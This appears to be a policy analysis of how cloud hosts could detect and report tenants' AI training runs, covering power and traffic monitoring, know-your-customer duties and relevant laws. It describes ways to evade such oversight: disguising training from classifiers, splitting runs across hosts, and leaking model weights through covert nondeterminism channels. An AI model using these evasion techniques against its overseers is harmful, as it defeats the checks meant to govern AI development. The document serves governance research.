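A host's billing records show how many chips a tenant uses and for how long, but not what the tenant uses them for. Workload classification is the attempt to infer this from outside signals such as power use and network traffic. In tests, it has recognised training very well when nobody tried to hide it, and often well when somebody did. But nearly all of those tests used a single chip, a single server or a simulation. Reinforcement learning, an important late stage of training, is also harder to recognise because much of it is inference.

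In most of the research, an inspector checks on a data-centre operator who may be cheating. The operator controls the software but can't tamper with the inspector's sensors. On a rented cluster the host can take the inspector's place, because the tenant runs the software while the host owns the power cables and the network. A lease can therefore make detection easier than it would be at a developer's own site, provided the host wants to know what the tenant is doing, which it may not if the tenant is paying it billions.

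### Why training has a rhythm

In a training step, the model makes predictions about a batch of data (the forward pass), then the software works out how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much as inference for the same amount of text.

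In a large training run, power use drops sharply each time the chips pause together to exchange results. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), measured swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. The paper estimates that 100,000 synchronized H100s would raise and lower the load on the grid by about 67 megawatts. Inference doesn't have this synchronized pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

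Training also produces much more traffic between chips than inference does. At every training step, the chips have to combine a new set of updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, each set comes to two terabytes at two bytes per weight.

Many hosts already measure power and traffic, so they have much of what they need to spot training that a tenant isn't hiding. Ansari cites classifiers that used such signals, along with readings from individual machines, to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. In April 2026 he found no systematic test against people who disguised their work, but researchers have since published several.

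### Reading the chips' own counters

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, almost half of them disguised, and inference for 352. The rest included cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation. A classifier made of 400 decision trees, which vote on the answer, distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also classified undisguised runs correctly more than 99 per cent of the time on a type of GPU that was missing from its training data.

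The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the work that wasn't training. If a host classified every half-minute separately with that error rate, a chip that served customers all day would set off about 88 false alarms. The host would have to wait for a pattern to persist, which is reasonable when a large training run lasts for weeks.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised work that used several GPUs, even when it hadn't seen that kind of disguise before. It did worst against an opponent who knew how it worked, catching between 43 and 87 per cent when the disguises were new. No test used more than eight GPUs at once.

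The method works only if the readings are genuine. An ordinary cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system beneath them, so the host can collect the readings itself. A developer that rents dedicated machines usually installs its own operating system and could supply false readings. The host may still be able to read power and temperature through its management tools, but the classifier used all nine readings. To rely on the method at a site like Colossus, a host would need chips that sign their readings, as O'Gara and colleagues propose.

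### A sensor on the power cable

An external sensor avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion weights, as well as 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before.

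The weight update was the clearest sign of training. During an update the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, and its power use drops briefly in a distinctive way. Accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower probe would have been enough.

They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of them for three of the four disguises, without having been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule that checked for the update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. However, every training recording contained at least one complete update. A large run can take ten seconds or more per step, so a real monitor would have to record for longer than five seconds.

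*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested monitoring software that learned only what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. The test used one H200 GPU and a small model with 168 million weights. Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary requests to the model. The software caught all 188 bursts that counted, typically within three seconds.

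The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no false alarms while the chip was serving the model, though half an hour is too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour.

This approach also needs an honest recording of the permitted work. If the tenant secretly trains while the inspector makes the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted. Even honest recordings go out of date. In one check, software using a short recording from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. A tenant like Anthropic would have to declare every kind of work it does and make new recordings as its models changed. If the host made the recordings, it would learn far more about a competitor than it does from billing records. An alarm also shows only that the work was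 undeclared, so an undeclared scientific calculation would set it off too.

Kimpson also tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using the same type of chip but different measuring equipment and workloads. One classifier labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. The 97 per cent accuracy therefore applies to one experimental set-up, and a host couldn't assume it would get the same result by downloading the software.

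### One meter for a whole site

A host would find it much easier to install one power meter than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the single-meter approach in a simulation, because real measurements of whole sites are trade secrets. They adapted a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In their simulation, power stays high for 55 to 80 per cent of each training step, then falls by about 30 per cent while the chips exchange results. Steps take about a second, but their length drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. They tracked this drift with a method from sonar.

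The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to about a third. An ordinary billing meter, which typically reports about every 15 minutes, would be too slow.

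Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding a training run, and only one worked well. At its strongest, it hid 73 per cent of five-minute periods. But training lasts much longer than five minutes, so the evidence adds up. Over a simulated day, they caught at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way, and raised only three false alarms in 2,000 days without a hidden run. Nearly all the runs they missed would have escaped a test of any length.

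This disguise made the model learn less from each calculation, though it didn't slow the chips down. In trials with a small model of 30 million weights, it took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. The version that escaped detection most often needed 93 per cent more, which would add about $171 million to the $184 million cost of a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s. Nobody has shown that the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

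The simulation also made detection easier in some ways. Its search covered steps lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but some real runs have slower swings. An inspector could search for those too, using longer stretches of data. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of requests together, may also produce regular swings.

Data-centre owners also have reasons to remove the signal. Large, sudden swings in power use can destabilise the grid, and *EasyRider* (2026) reports that they have already led to the rejection of some proposed data centres. The paper proposes a power supply for training racks that smooths out the swings, so that the power drawn from the grid would change gradually over tens of seconds instead of dropping suddenly. A meter at the site's grid connection might then show very little of the signal, even if nobody was trying to hide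 it. To pick it up, the meter would have to be on the chips' side of any battery, or on the battery itself, because the battery's charging follows the same pattern. A host could arrange that much more easily than an electricity company.

### Working out the size of a run

Recognising training doesn't tell an inspector whether the run is a large one. Electricity use looks like a promising guide, since every calculation takes energy. The total is:

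energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overhead

Electricity use is hard to convert into an amount of computing because the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips ranging from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending on the precision of the arithmetic and the numbers involved.

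By one calculation, a power meter would, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of everything the machine could have done in that time at its declared precision. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work could use faster, less precise arithmetic. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

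Even that would allow a lot of computation on a big cluster. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the A100 result also held for H100s, 5.9 per cent would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds one of the thresholds legislators have used.

The host of a rented cluster has a better starting point because its billing records set an upper limit on the size of any training run. The host can lower that limit if it can also tell how much of the chips' time was spent on training. Network traffic records could help show whether 100,000 chips were training one model or ten, because chips training the same model have to exchange updates.

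### Recording the traffic

Another proposal is to record what goes in and out of a cluster and check it afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for all the links between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes each group of data packets. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that the declared work gives those results.

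The inspector doesn't need to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* random checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is.

The gateway would make it hard to get a finished model out of the building without leaving evidence, though it wouldn't stop a hidden training run or detect one directly. An operator could still smuggle data out, because running the same model twice can give slightly different answers, and those differences can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the computation more exactly repeatable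 would reduce the leak. The inspector would also have to make sure that the site had no other connections. Nobody has built the gateway yet, though its designers think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

On a rented cluster, the host could install the gateway, but the tenant would have to store the data and take part in the checks. The tenant could encrypt its traffic before it reached the gateway and keep the keys, so a rival host couldn't read the traffic.

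Recording traffic inside the cluster would give more direct evidence of training than metering power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps on each chip's or server's connections that would save random samples of the traffic for an inspector to compare with the declared work. This is also far more intrusive, because the samples could contain pieces of the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests making large-scale training impractical instead of trying to detect it. In the paper's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to customers but not the updates for a large training run. A host could offer such a cluster on a cheaper "inference only" lease. That lease would be no use to a tenant that wanted to switch the same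 machines between training and inference, as Anthropic does.

### Several tenants on a real site

The methods ask for different things from the host and the tenant, and researchers have tested none of them on a large cluster.

| Method | Needed from the host | Needed from the tenant | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Readings that the tenant can't alter | Nothing, unless it controls the operating system | 8 GPUs |
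| Power-cable sensor that recognises training | Access to the machines | Nothing | 1 GPU |
| Power-cable sensor that recognises declared work | Access to the machines and supervised recordings | A full list of its work and honest examples | 1 GPU |
| Site power meter | A fast meter on the chips' side of any battery | Nothing | Simulation |
| Record of outside traffic | A gateway on every link and a search for other links | Stored data and repeat runs on request | Not yet built |

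The results for one chip and for a whole site don't confirm each other, because they rely on different signals. The site measurement depends on the pause when many chips exchange results, which doesn't occur when a chip works alone. When Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100 during training, the beat of training changed its power use by only about 0.4 per cent. On a real cluster, the signal may also be weakened by software that keeps the chips computing while they communicate. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, which describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs, assumes training software of this kind.

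A site meter is harder to interpret when several users share the site. In the simulation, one job used 90 per cent of the computing power, which could also happen at Colossus 1 if Anthropic gave most of the cluster to a single run. At Colossus 2, where SpaceX has trained Grok alongside its tenants' work, a site meter might detect a training run without showing whose it was.

The host could solve this by metering each tenant's racks separately. At Meta's site, electrical panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts supply the racks, and Meta already has power sensors at that level. Dividing the site's 150 megawatts by its 83,000 GPUs suggests that one panel supplies roughly 110 GPUs. Panel meters could therefore separate the tenants, as long as no two tenants shared a panel. The meters would also have to be fast enough to record individual training steps.

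A host wouldn't need a sensor on every chip. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of the chips, 300 sensors placed at random would have a 95 per cent chance of covering at least one chip in the run. But at the rate in Kimpson's test, 300 sensors would produce about 34 false alarms an hour between them. The host could ignore isolated alarms and look for several sensors going off together, which should happen if the chips are training in step.

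These problems are manageable when a single tenant does a large pre-training run on its own cluster and doesn't try to hide it. The power use, the traffic and the steady use of thousands of chips all indicate training, and the host can probably recognise the run from records it already has. There is much less evidence that a host could recognise disguised training. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work from power use would be difficult if a government was trying to hide it. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but the disguises came from small research teams, and a company or government with a lot at stake would try harder.

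### When training looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores its answers, and a training program updates the weights to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 language models, treats generating answers and updating the weights as separate computing jobs and finds that generating answers takes most of the time and energy.

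The share of reinforcement learning time spent generating answers varies with their length. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour and Assuncao (2026) measured 49 per cent for one set of tasks and 58 per cent for a version with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95 per cent when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or longer. Developers use the same kind of software to generate these answers as they do to serve customers.

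*RLPE* (2026) describes training a model with 9 billion weights on five Nvidia B200s in a rented cloud. Two of the chips held and updated the model, one ran the latest version to produce answers, and two ran another model to help score those answers. A perfect detector on any of the last three would correctly report inference, even though all five chips were working on one training run. The run took 9 to 14 hours for 50 steps, or about 11 to 17 minutes a step. An inspector would usually learn very little about a cycle that slow from a five-second recording.

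Continuous monitoring of the chips that update the weights should still work, since Kimpson's monitor detected bursts of training only a few seconds long. But Kimpson, like Gargiulo and Kulp, tested ordinary training, not reinforcement learning. Detection with a site meter would be harder, because the beat is weaker if three-fifths of the chips are generating answers at their own pace, and it keeps stopping if all the chips switch between generating answers and updating the weights.

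Developers also use inference to create training data. The Olmo 3 project used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer for this. A detector would correctly label that work as inference, even though the work was done entirely to train a model. No sensor can determine whether such work should count as training compute, so any rule based on training compute has to specify whether it does.

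*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that compute oversight focused on training because models gained their abilities there, and that it now has to cover inference too. Commercial platforms already have many of the tools for this, but those tools work much less well against capable users who don't cooperate. Monitoring inference also raises a bigger privacy problem than monitoring training, because a host may have to read the questions and answers to learn what the inference is for.

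A developer with several hosts could split reinforcement learning between them, generating answers at one site and updating the weights at another. If Anthropic generated answers on Colossus and updated the weights at Amazon, SpaceX's power meters would show only inference. Network traffic might offer a clue, because the machines generating answers need new weights after each update. For a model with a trillion weights, that could mean two terabytes arriving every few minutes, whereas machines that serve customers load a new model much less often. But encryption would prevent SpaceX from telling whether the data were weights, and Anthropic could send less of it by transmitting only the changes.

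## Should hosts have to check what their tenants are doing?

Banks have to identify their customers, keep records of large payments and tell the government about suspicious ones. In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Heim and colleagues developed the idea in March 2024, using a US executive order of the time as their example. That order was revoked by another in January 2025, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A regulator can deal with a handful of hosts more easily than with every company that might train a model, and the hosts already have the billing records and can switch off the machines.

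### Four jobs for a host

Heim and colleagues give hosts four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting the tenant's weights, algorithms and data from theft. To do this, the host needs to know who enters its buildings and who has administrator rights, but almost nothing about the tenant's work. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments set security standards for any host whose machines can train frontier models, as the US already does for health and defence data. The standards would protect tenants from outsiders more than from the host.

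The host records customers' names and payment details, the chips they rent and the hours they use them. The government could use totals from many customers to follow trends in AI development. After an accident, it could use individual customers' records to find out who trained the model involved. Heim and colleagues propose that hosts disclose most of this information only in response to a lawful demand.

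Verifying is more active, because the host checks what the customer has told it. Identity documents show who the customer is, billing records show how much compute it could have used, and power and network readings suggest whether it was training a model. The host can't confirm which data went into the model without seeing the customer's code and files. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what a large job is for. The host would then run an automatic classifier on the job and ask questions if the result didn't match the declaration. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

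Enforcing means refusing, slowing or cutting off a customer's access. A host might have to withhold a large cluster until the tenant proved that it had notified the government of its training run. Hosts already close accounts, which is easy, but blocking a particular model is much harder because the host doesn't know which model a job is running. Heim and colleagues want formal rules for these decisions and a way for the customer to appeal.

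By April 2026, Ansari considered billing records and refusing access ready to use. He rated identity checks slightly less ready, because a customer that one host turns away can go to another unless the hosts coordinate.

### Know your customer, step by step

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government first sets a threshold in total FLOP, which it reviews regularly. They suggested starting at about the compute used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a start-up wants to rent 20,000 H100s.

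The host first has to identify the start-up. It collects the company's registration, address and tax number, and the names of its directors, board members, key staff and "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. For each person, it records a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It checks all this against official registers and asks in general terms what the chips are for. An order this large takes weeks to negotiate, so the host can usually finish the checks before the start-up gets access.

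The host then counts chip-hours. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the start-up's chips would reach half the threshold after about 72 days and 80 per cent of it after about 116. Egan and Heim suggest a warning at each of these points. The start-up would cross the threshold on about day 145, and if the host still hadn't completed the identity check, it would have to end the start-up's access. The host also watches for changes, such as a much larger order or signs that a customer is training models after saying it would only run finished ones.

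Hosts would not report most customers above the threshold to the government, only those that fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because they are on a sanctions list or can't explain where their money comes from. Another suggested warning sign is a request for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. Such a request might have been unusual in 2023, but in 2026 it is ordinary business for Anthropic and OpenAI. If a customer broke the rules, the government could order the host to pause or stop serving that customer.

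Crossing the threshold doesn't prove that a customer has trained a large model. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use may be two to four times what goes into the final run, because developers also run experiments. The government would also need to set a period for the count, since a customer who keeps using compute will eventually cross any total. A company that used 1,000 H100s steadily to answer its users' questions would reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months.

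Later work has questioned the focus on training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that users can increasingly make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time per task or better tools. A training threshold misses these gains, so they also consider monitoring inference in the cloud. A host might look for unusual bursts of use, or automatically scan some customers' activity for signs of misuse such as work on pathogens. They think these signals would work best in combination, but doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. They write that nobody has yet studied its feasibility in depth.

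### Privacy, cost and ways around the host

Privacy is the most common objection to these schemes. Goemans and colleagues cite the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which argued in 2024 that identity checks by cloud companies are incompatible with privacy rules and other regulations. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme covers only a few very large corporate customers, and that European privacy law mainly protects individuals. This answers the objection well for data on chip-hours, but less fully for directors' home addresses and birth dates, which a host would hold for perhaps only a few dozen people per tenant. Monitoring inference would be far more intrusive, because the host might have to read what millions of people had typed.

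Financial institutions spent about $40.7 billion in the US on preventing financial crime in 2022, and $274 billion worldwide. Compute hosts would spend far less because they have far fewer customers to check. Even a million-dollar investigation would add about half a per cent to the $184 million cost of a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s. The burden would grow if the threshold stayed fixed while chips became cheaper, because more ordinary customers would cross it. Small hosts would also find the checks harder to afford than Amazon, and Heim and colleagues worry that this could strengthen the hyperscalers.

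A customer might move to a country with weaker rules. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues propose an international agreement like the one on money laundering, possibly backed by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that stay out. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further, making identity checks part of a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a limit. Such an agreement would be hard to reach. In the meantime, the shortage of large clusters gives some protection, because a developer that leaves a 200,000-GPU site can't easily find another abroad.

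A developer that owns its cluster has no host to check it. Heim and colleagues would make such a company keep the same records on itself, with whistleblowers and government inspectors to discourage it from lying. They compare the company to a corporation that runs its own bank. Ansari notes that inspections need no new technology but take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

This gap is likely to grow as Anthropic leases more of its own equipment through Anthropic Direct. A landlord knows how much electricity the site uses, but it doesn't bill by the chip-hour and may not know how many chips are inside. If the duty applied only to cloud companies, Anthropic would move a large part of its compute outside the duty without intending to evade it.

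### One training run, four hosts

Suppose a tenant uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP at each of four hosts for the same training run. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 per cent over a threshold of 10^26. Each host sees only 30 per cent of the threshold, too little to trigger even Egan and Heim's first warning. Researchers call splitting a run this way "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting a bank deposit to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

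At 40 per cent of peak speed, 25,000 H100s would take about 35 days to do each share. The tenant could use the hosts one after another, copying the partly trained model from each to the next, and finish in about 139 days with hardly any wasted computing. For a model with a trillion weights, the tenant would only have to move a 14-terabyte checkpoint three times.

It could also use all four hosts at once and finish in 35 days, but the four copies of the model would have to exchange updates. If each step took ten seconds and each update was two terabytes, every site would have to send about 1.6 terabits a second. Newer methods let each copy train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. If the copies exchanged updates every 500 steps, each site would send one every 83 minutes, an average of about 3.2 gigabits a second. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1,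 a real training run over the internet that synchronised every 38 minutes.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to catch both versions. Each host would look for jobs that might be training and use more than about 10^24 FLOP, 1 per cent of the limit, and report them to a central body under an identifier for the customer. Each of the four shares in the example is 30 times that threshold. The central body would add up the customer's consecutive jobs, as well as jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total passed 10^26 FLOP, it would send an inspector.

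Seferis and Fist also set a limit on speed, because a tenant could otherwise stay below the total for a long time by working slowly. The central body would flag any work fast enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. They reason that a model that took longer would be out of date before it was finished.

Their case is theoretical. It assumes that fewer than ten hosts can support a frontier training run, that those hosts know who their customers are and report large jobs, and that developers want to finish within about 18 months. The first assumption is already doubtful, since Anthropic alone has large deals with at least seven hosts.

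The speed limit would also catch almost every large tenant. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years takes only about 2,600 H100s, and a job above that rate could go to an inspector even if it only served customers. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be involved and consider a missed training run much worse. But if every large tenant is inspected, the software does little more than list them, and the inspectors still have to find out which jobs belonged to which model.

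Rahman and Tajdari warn that the whole defence fails if tenants can disguise training from their individual hosts. Seferis and Fist are less worried, because tenants can add activity to disguise a job but can't remove the computing it needs. Their rough test checks for scale, so it should work even when a more exact classifier fails.

Researchers disagree more sharply about monitoring the traffic between hosts. Seferis and Fist think the traffic would be detectable even if it were cut a thousandfold, and that only a method that exchanged almost no data would escape detection. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that monitoring internet traffic would probably be ineffective, because a determined and skilled developer can evade it too easily. It recommends instead tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, restricting unregistered hardware, and using ordinary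 intelligence and police work. Large tenants such as Anthropic also have innocent reasons to move data between hosts.

A simpler rule would add up all the computing a customer did at every host, whether or not the sites exchanged data. It would catch the tenant in the example, but it would also add some unrelated jobs together. To avoid the rule, the tenant would have to rent under four different names, which is why the check on owners matters. Five partners who each owned 20 per cent of a customer would fall below the ownership limit, though the host would still have to identify anyone who had substantial control.

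Splitting is most useful for a run just above the threshold. Heim and colleagues point out that each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much compute as the last. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need more than ten hosts to keep each share below 10^26, and few developers could find that many with enough spare chips. Splitting couldn't hide Anthropic's size, since the company could use 10^26 FLOP at Colossus 1 in about 13 days. For Anthropic, splitting could hide only which jobs belonged to the same run.

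### What the hosts would have to share

Adding up the four shares requires the same customer identifier from every host, along with the dates, chip type and chip-hours. The volume of data leaving each site would help connect the jobs. Neither step requires the code, the training data or the weights.

The hosts could exchange these records directly, but US competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their customers. US authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyberattacks, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

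That protects most customers, but not a developer that rents from its competitors. If SpaceX and Google compared lists and added up Anthropic's chip-hours, each would learn how much compute Anthropic was using at the other. A central body is better in this case because it can receive the records from both hosts and tell neither of them the total.

### When the host is a competitor

Heim and colleagues worried about hosts that were too close to their tenants, as Microsoft was to OpenAI in 2024. Both companies gain from rapid progress, so they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and rules to keep host and tenant independent. SpaceX differs because it gains from Anthropic's rent but loses if Claude takes customers from Grok. Google has both problems, since it owns part of Anthropic and competes with it.

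A host that competes with its tenant could report too much. If a report led to an inspection, SpaceX might delay a new Claude model while losing almost nothing itself. It wouldn't have to lie, because Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts report when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and a competitor can easily persuade itself that it has such grounds.

The rent gives a host an incentive not to check. At full delivery, Anthropic's rent will be about $4.2 million an hour. From 1972 to 1985, the first years of the US bank reporting law, regulators didn't enforce it and few banks complied. A $500,000 fine on the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but Anthropic's rent would cover a fine of that size in about seven minutes.

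These two temptations can't be relied on to cancel each other out. A host short of tenants would tend to keep quiet about concerns, while one that wanted its chips back for its own models might be too quick to raise them. When rents change as fast as they did in 2026, the same host could go from one temptation to the other within a year.

Most of the danger comes from letting the host decide what to report. If every host had to send the same figures each month for every customer above the threshold, SpaceX couldn't single out Anthropic, and an auditor could check the figures against the host's invoices. Anthropic would also have little reason to leave over a report every other host had to make. SpaceX should have to file the same figures for Grok, which would give the regulator a comparison and discourage SpaceX from lobbying for rules that hurt only its tenants.

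Deciding when to refuse service is harder, because SpaceX has commercial reasons both to cut Anthropic off and to keep it as a tenant. It would be safer for the host to cut off a tenant only on a regulator's order, except in an emergency.

Egan and Heim's scheme could also give a rival information it doesn't have today. SpaceX would ask what Anthropic's chips were for and follow up if the use changed. If Anthropic had to declare the start of a large training run at Colossus, SpaceX could estimate when to expect the next Claude model. Anthropic would be safer declaring this to somebody else.

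### Who should report instead?

| Who reports | What it knows | A run split across hosts | Reason to misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The model, the run and its purpose | Knows the total | To avoid rules or delay |
| Host | The customer, chips, hours, power and traffic | Sees only its own share | To keep the rent or hurt a rival |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the tenant and hosts have to show it | Can work out the total if every host cooperates | To keep the client that pays it |

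Requiring tenants to declare their own work solves the problem of work being split between hosts, provided the tenant is honest, because the tenant knows what it did at all four hosts. The regulator can check the tenant's declaration against the hosts' records, even if the hosts don't assess those records themselves.

In the four-host example, the tenant might declare a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. The hosts' records would show enough chip-hours for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The tenant would have to explain the remaining 3 × 10^25 FLOP, perhaps as failed experiments or serving customers, and an auditor could ask for the job logs.

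This comparison works much less well for the largest developers. On a two-year lease of 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would be only 4 per cent of the total compute. Anthropic could plausibly attribute that much to experiments. An auditor would have to examine the accounts in detail, comparing the job schedule with saved checkpoints and interviewing the engineers who ran the jobs.

An auditor that does this needs protection from the commercial pressure that the host faces. If Anthropic or SpaceX chose and paid the auditor, it could lose a valuable client by reporting a problem, so the regulator should choose it and collect the fee from both companies. Its audits would also have limits. Ansari cites a 2026 framework for AI audits whose most demanding level includes surprise inspections, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers say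 this level isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Ordinary audits would catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies, but they might well miss deception that a developer had planned from the start.

When a tenant rents from a rival, it is therefore best to divide the checking among the host, the tenant and an auditor. The host should confirm the customer's identity, keep the chip-hour records and send them to the regulator automatically. The tenant should declare its large runs directly to the regulator, and an auditor with access to both sets of records should compare them. If the host cuts off a tenant in an emergency without waiting for an order, it should have to explain its decision to the regulator the same day, and the tenant should be able to appeal before the host gives the machines to anyone else.

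## Which laws apply to host and tenant, and who answers for an incident?

AI laws in Europe, California and New York place duties on the company that develops a model, whether or not it owns the machines. When Anthropic trains or runs Claude at Colossus, Anthropic has to publish the safety documents and report serious accidents. SpaceX has the same duties for Grok, but none for Claude. US policymakers have twice tried to regulate computing clusters as well, in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A host still has to obey older laws on security, privacy, stock-market disclosure and pollution, and in an accident some of these may matter more than the AI laws.

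| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duties | Size that triggers them | Duties on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Provider of the model | More than 10^25 FLOP for the strictest rules | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developer | More than 10^26 operations | None |
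| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Developers and holders of large clusters | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 a second | Report the cluster and identify foreign customers |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Developers and cluster operators | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a cluster capable of 10^20 a second | Check customers and be able to shut them down |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | None | None |
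| AI Kill Switch Act | Before a House committee | Company that operates and sells the AI system | Training worth over $100 million | None known |

### Who counts as the developer

The EU's AI Act places responsibility for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that develops the model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A tenant that trains a model on rented machines and sells it is therefore the provider, even if the host's managed service launched every job.

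The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure". Among the Act's rules for these models, the duty to protect infrastructure comes closest to covering the host. If Claude runs in Memphis, Anthropic has to answer to European regulators for the security of a building it doesn't own, and it controls that security mainly through the lease.

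California's SB 53 applies to much the same company. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use the necessary compute. The tenant initiates the training and uses the compute, which the host only supplies.

New York's RAISE Act copies this definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules under the act.

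The host could share the tenant's duties in a few cases. Under the New York State Senate's *AN ACT to amend the general business law* (2026), a "person" can be a joint venture or a group acting together. An ordinary lease wouldn't make the host and tenant such a group, but the April deal between SpaceX and Cursor might have made them one, since it included joint work on models.

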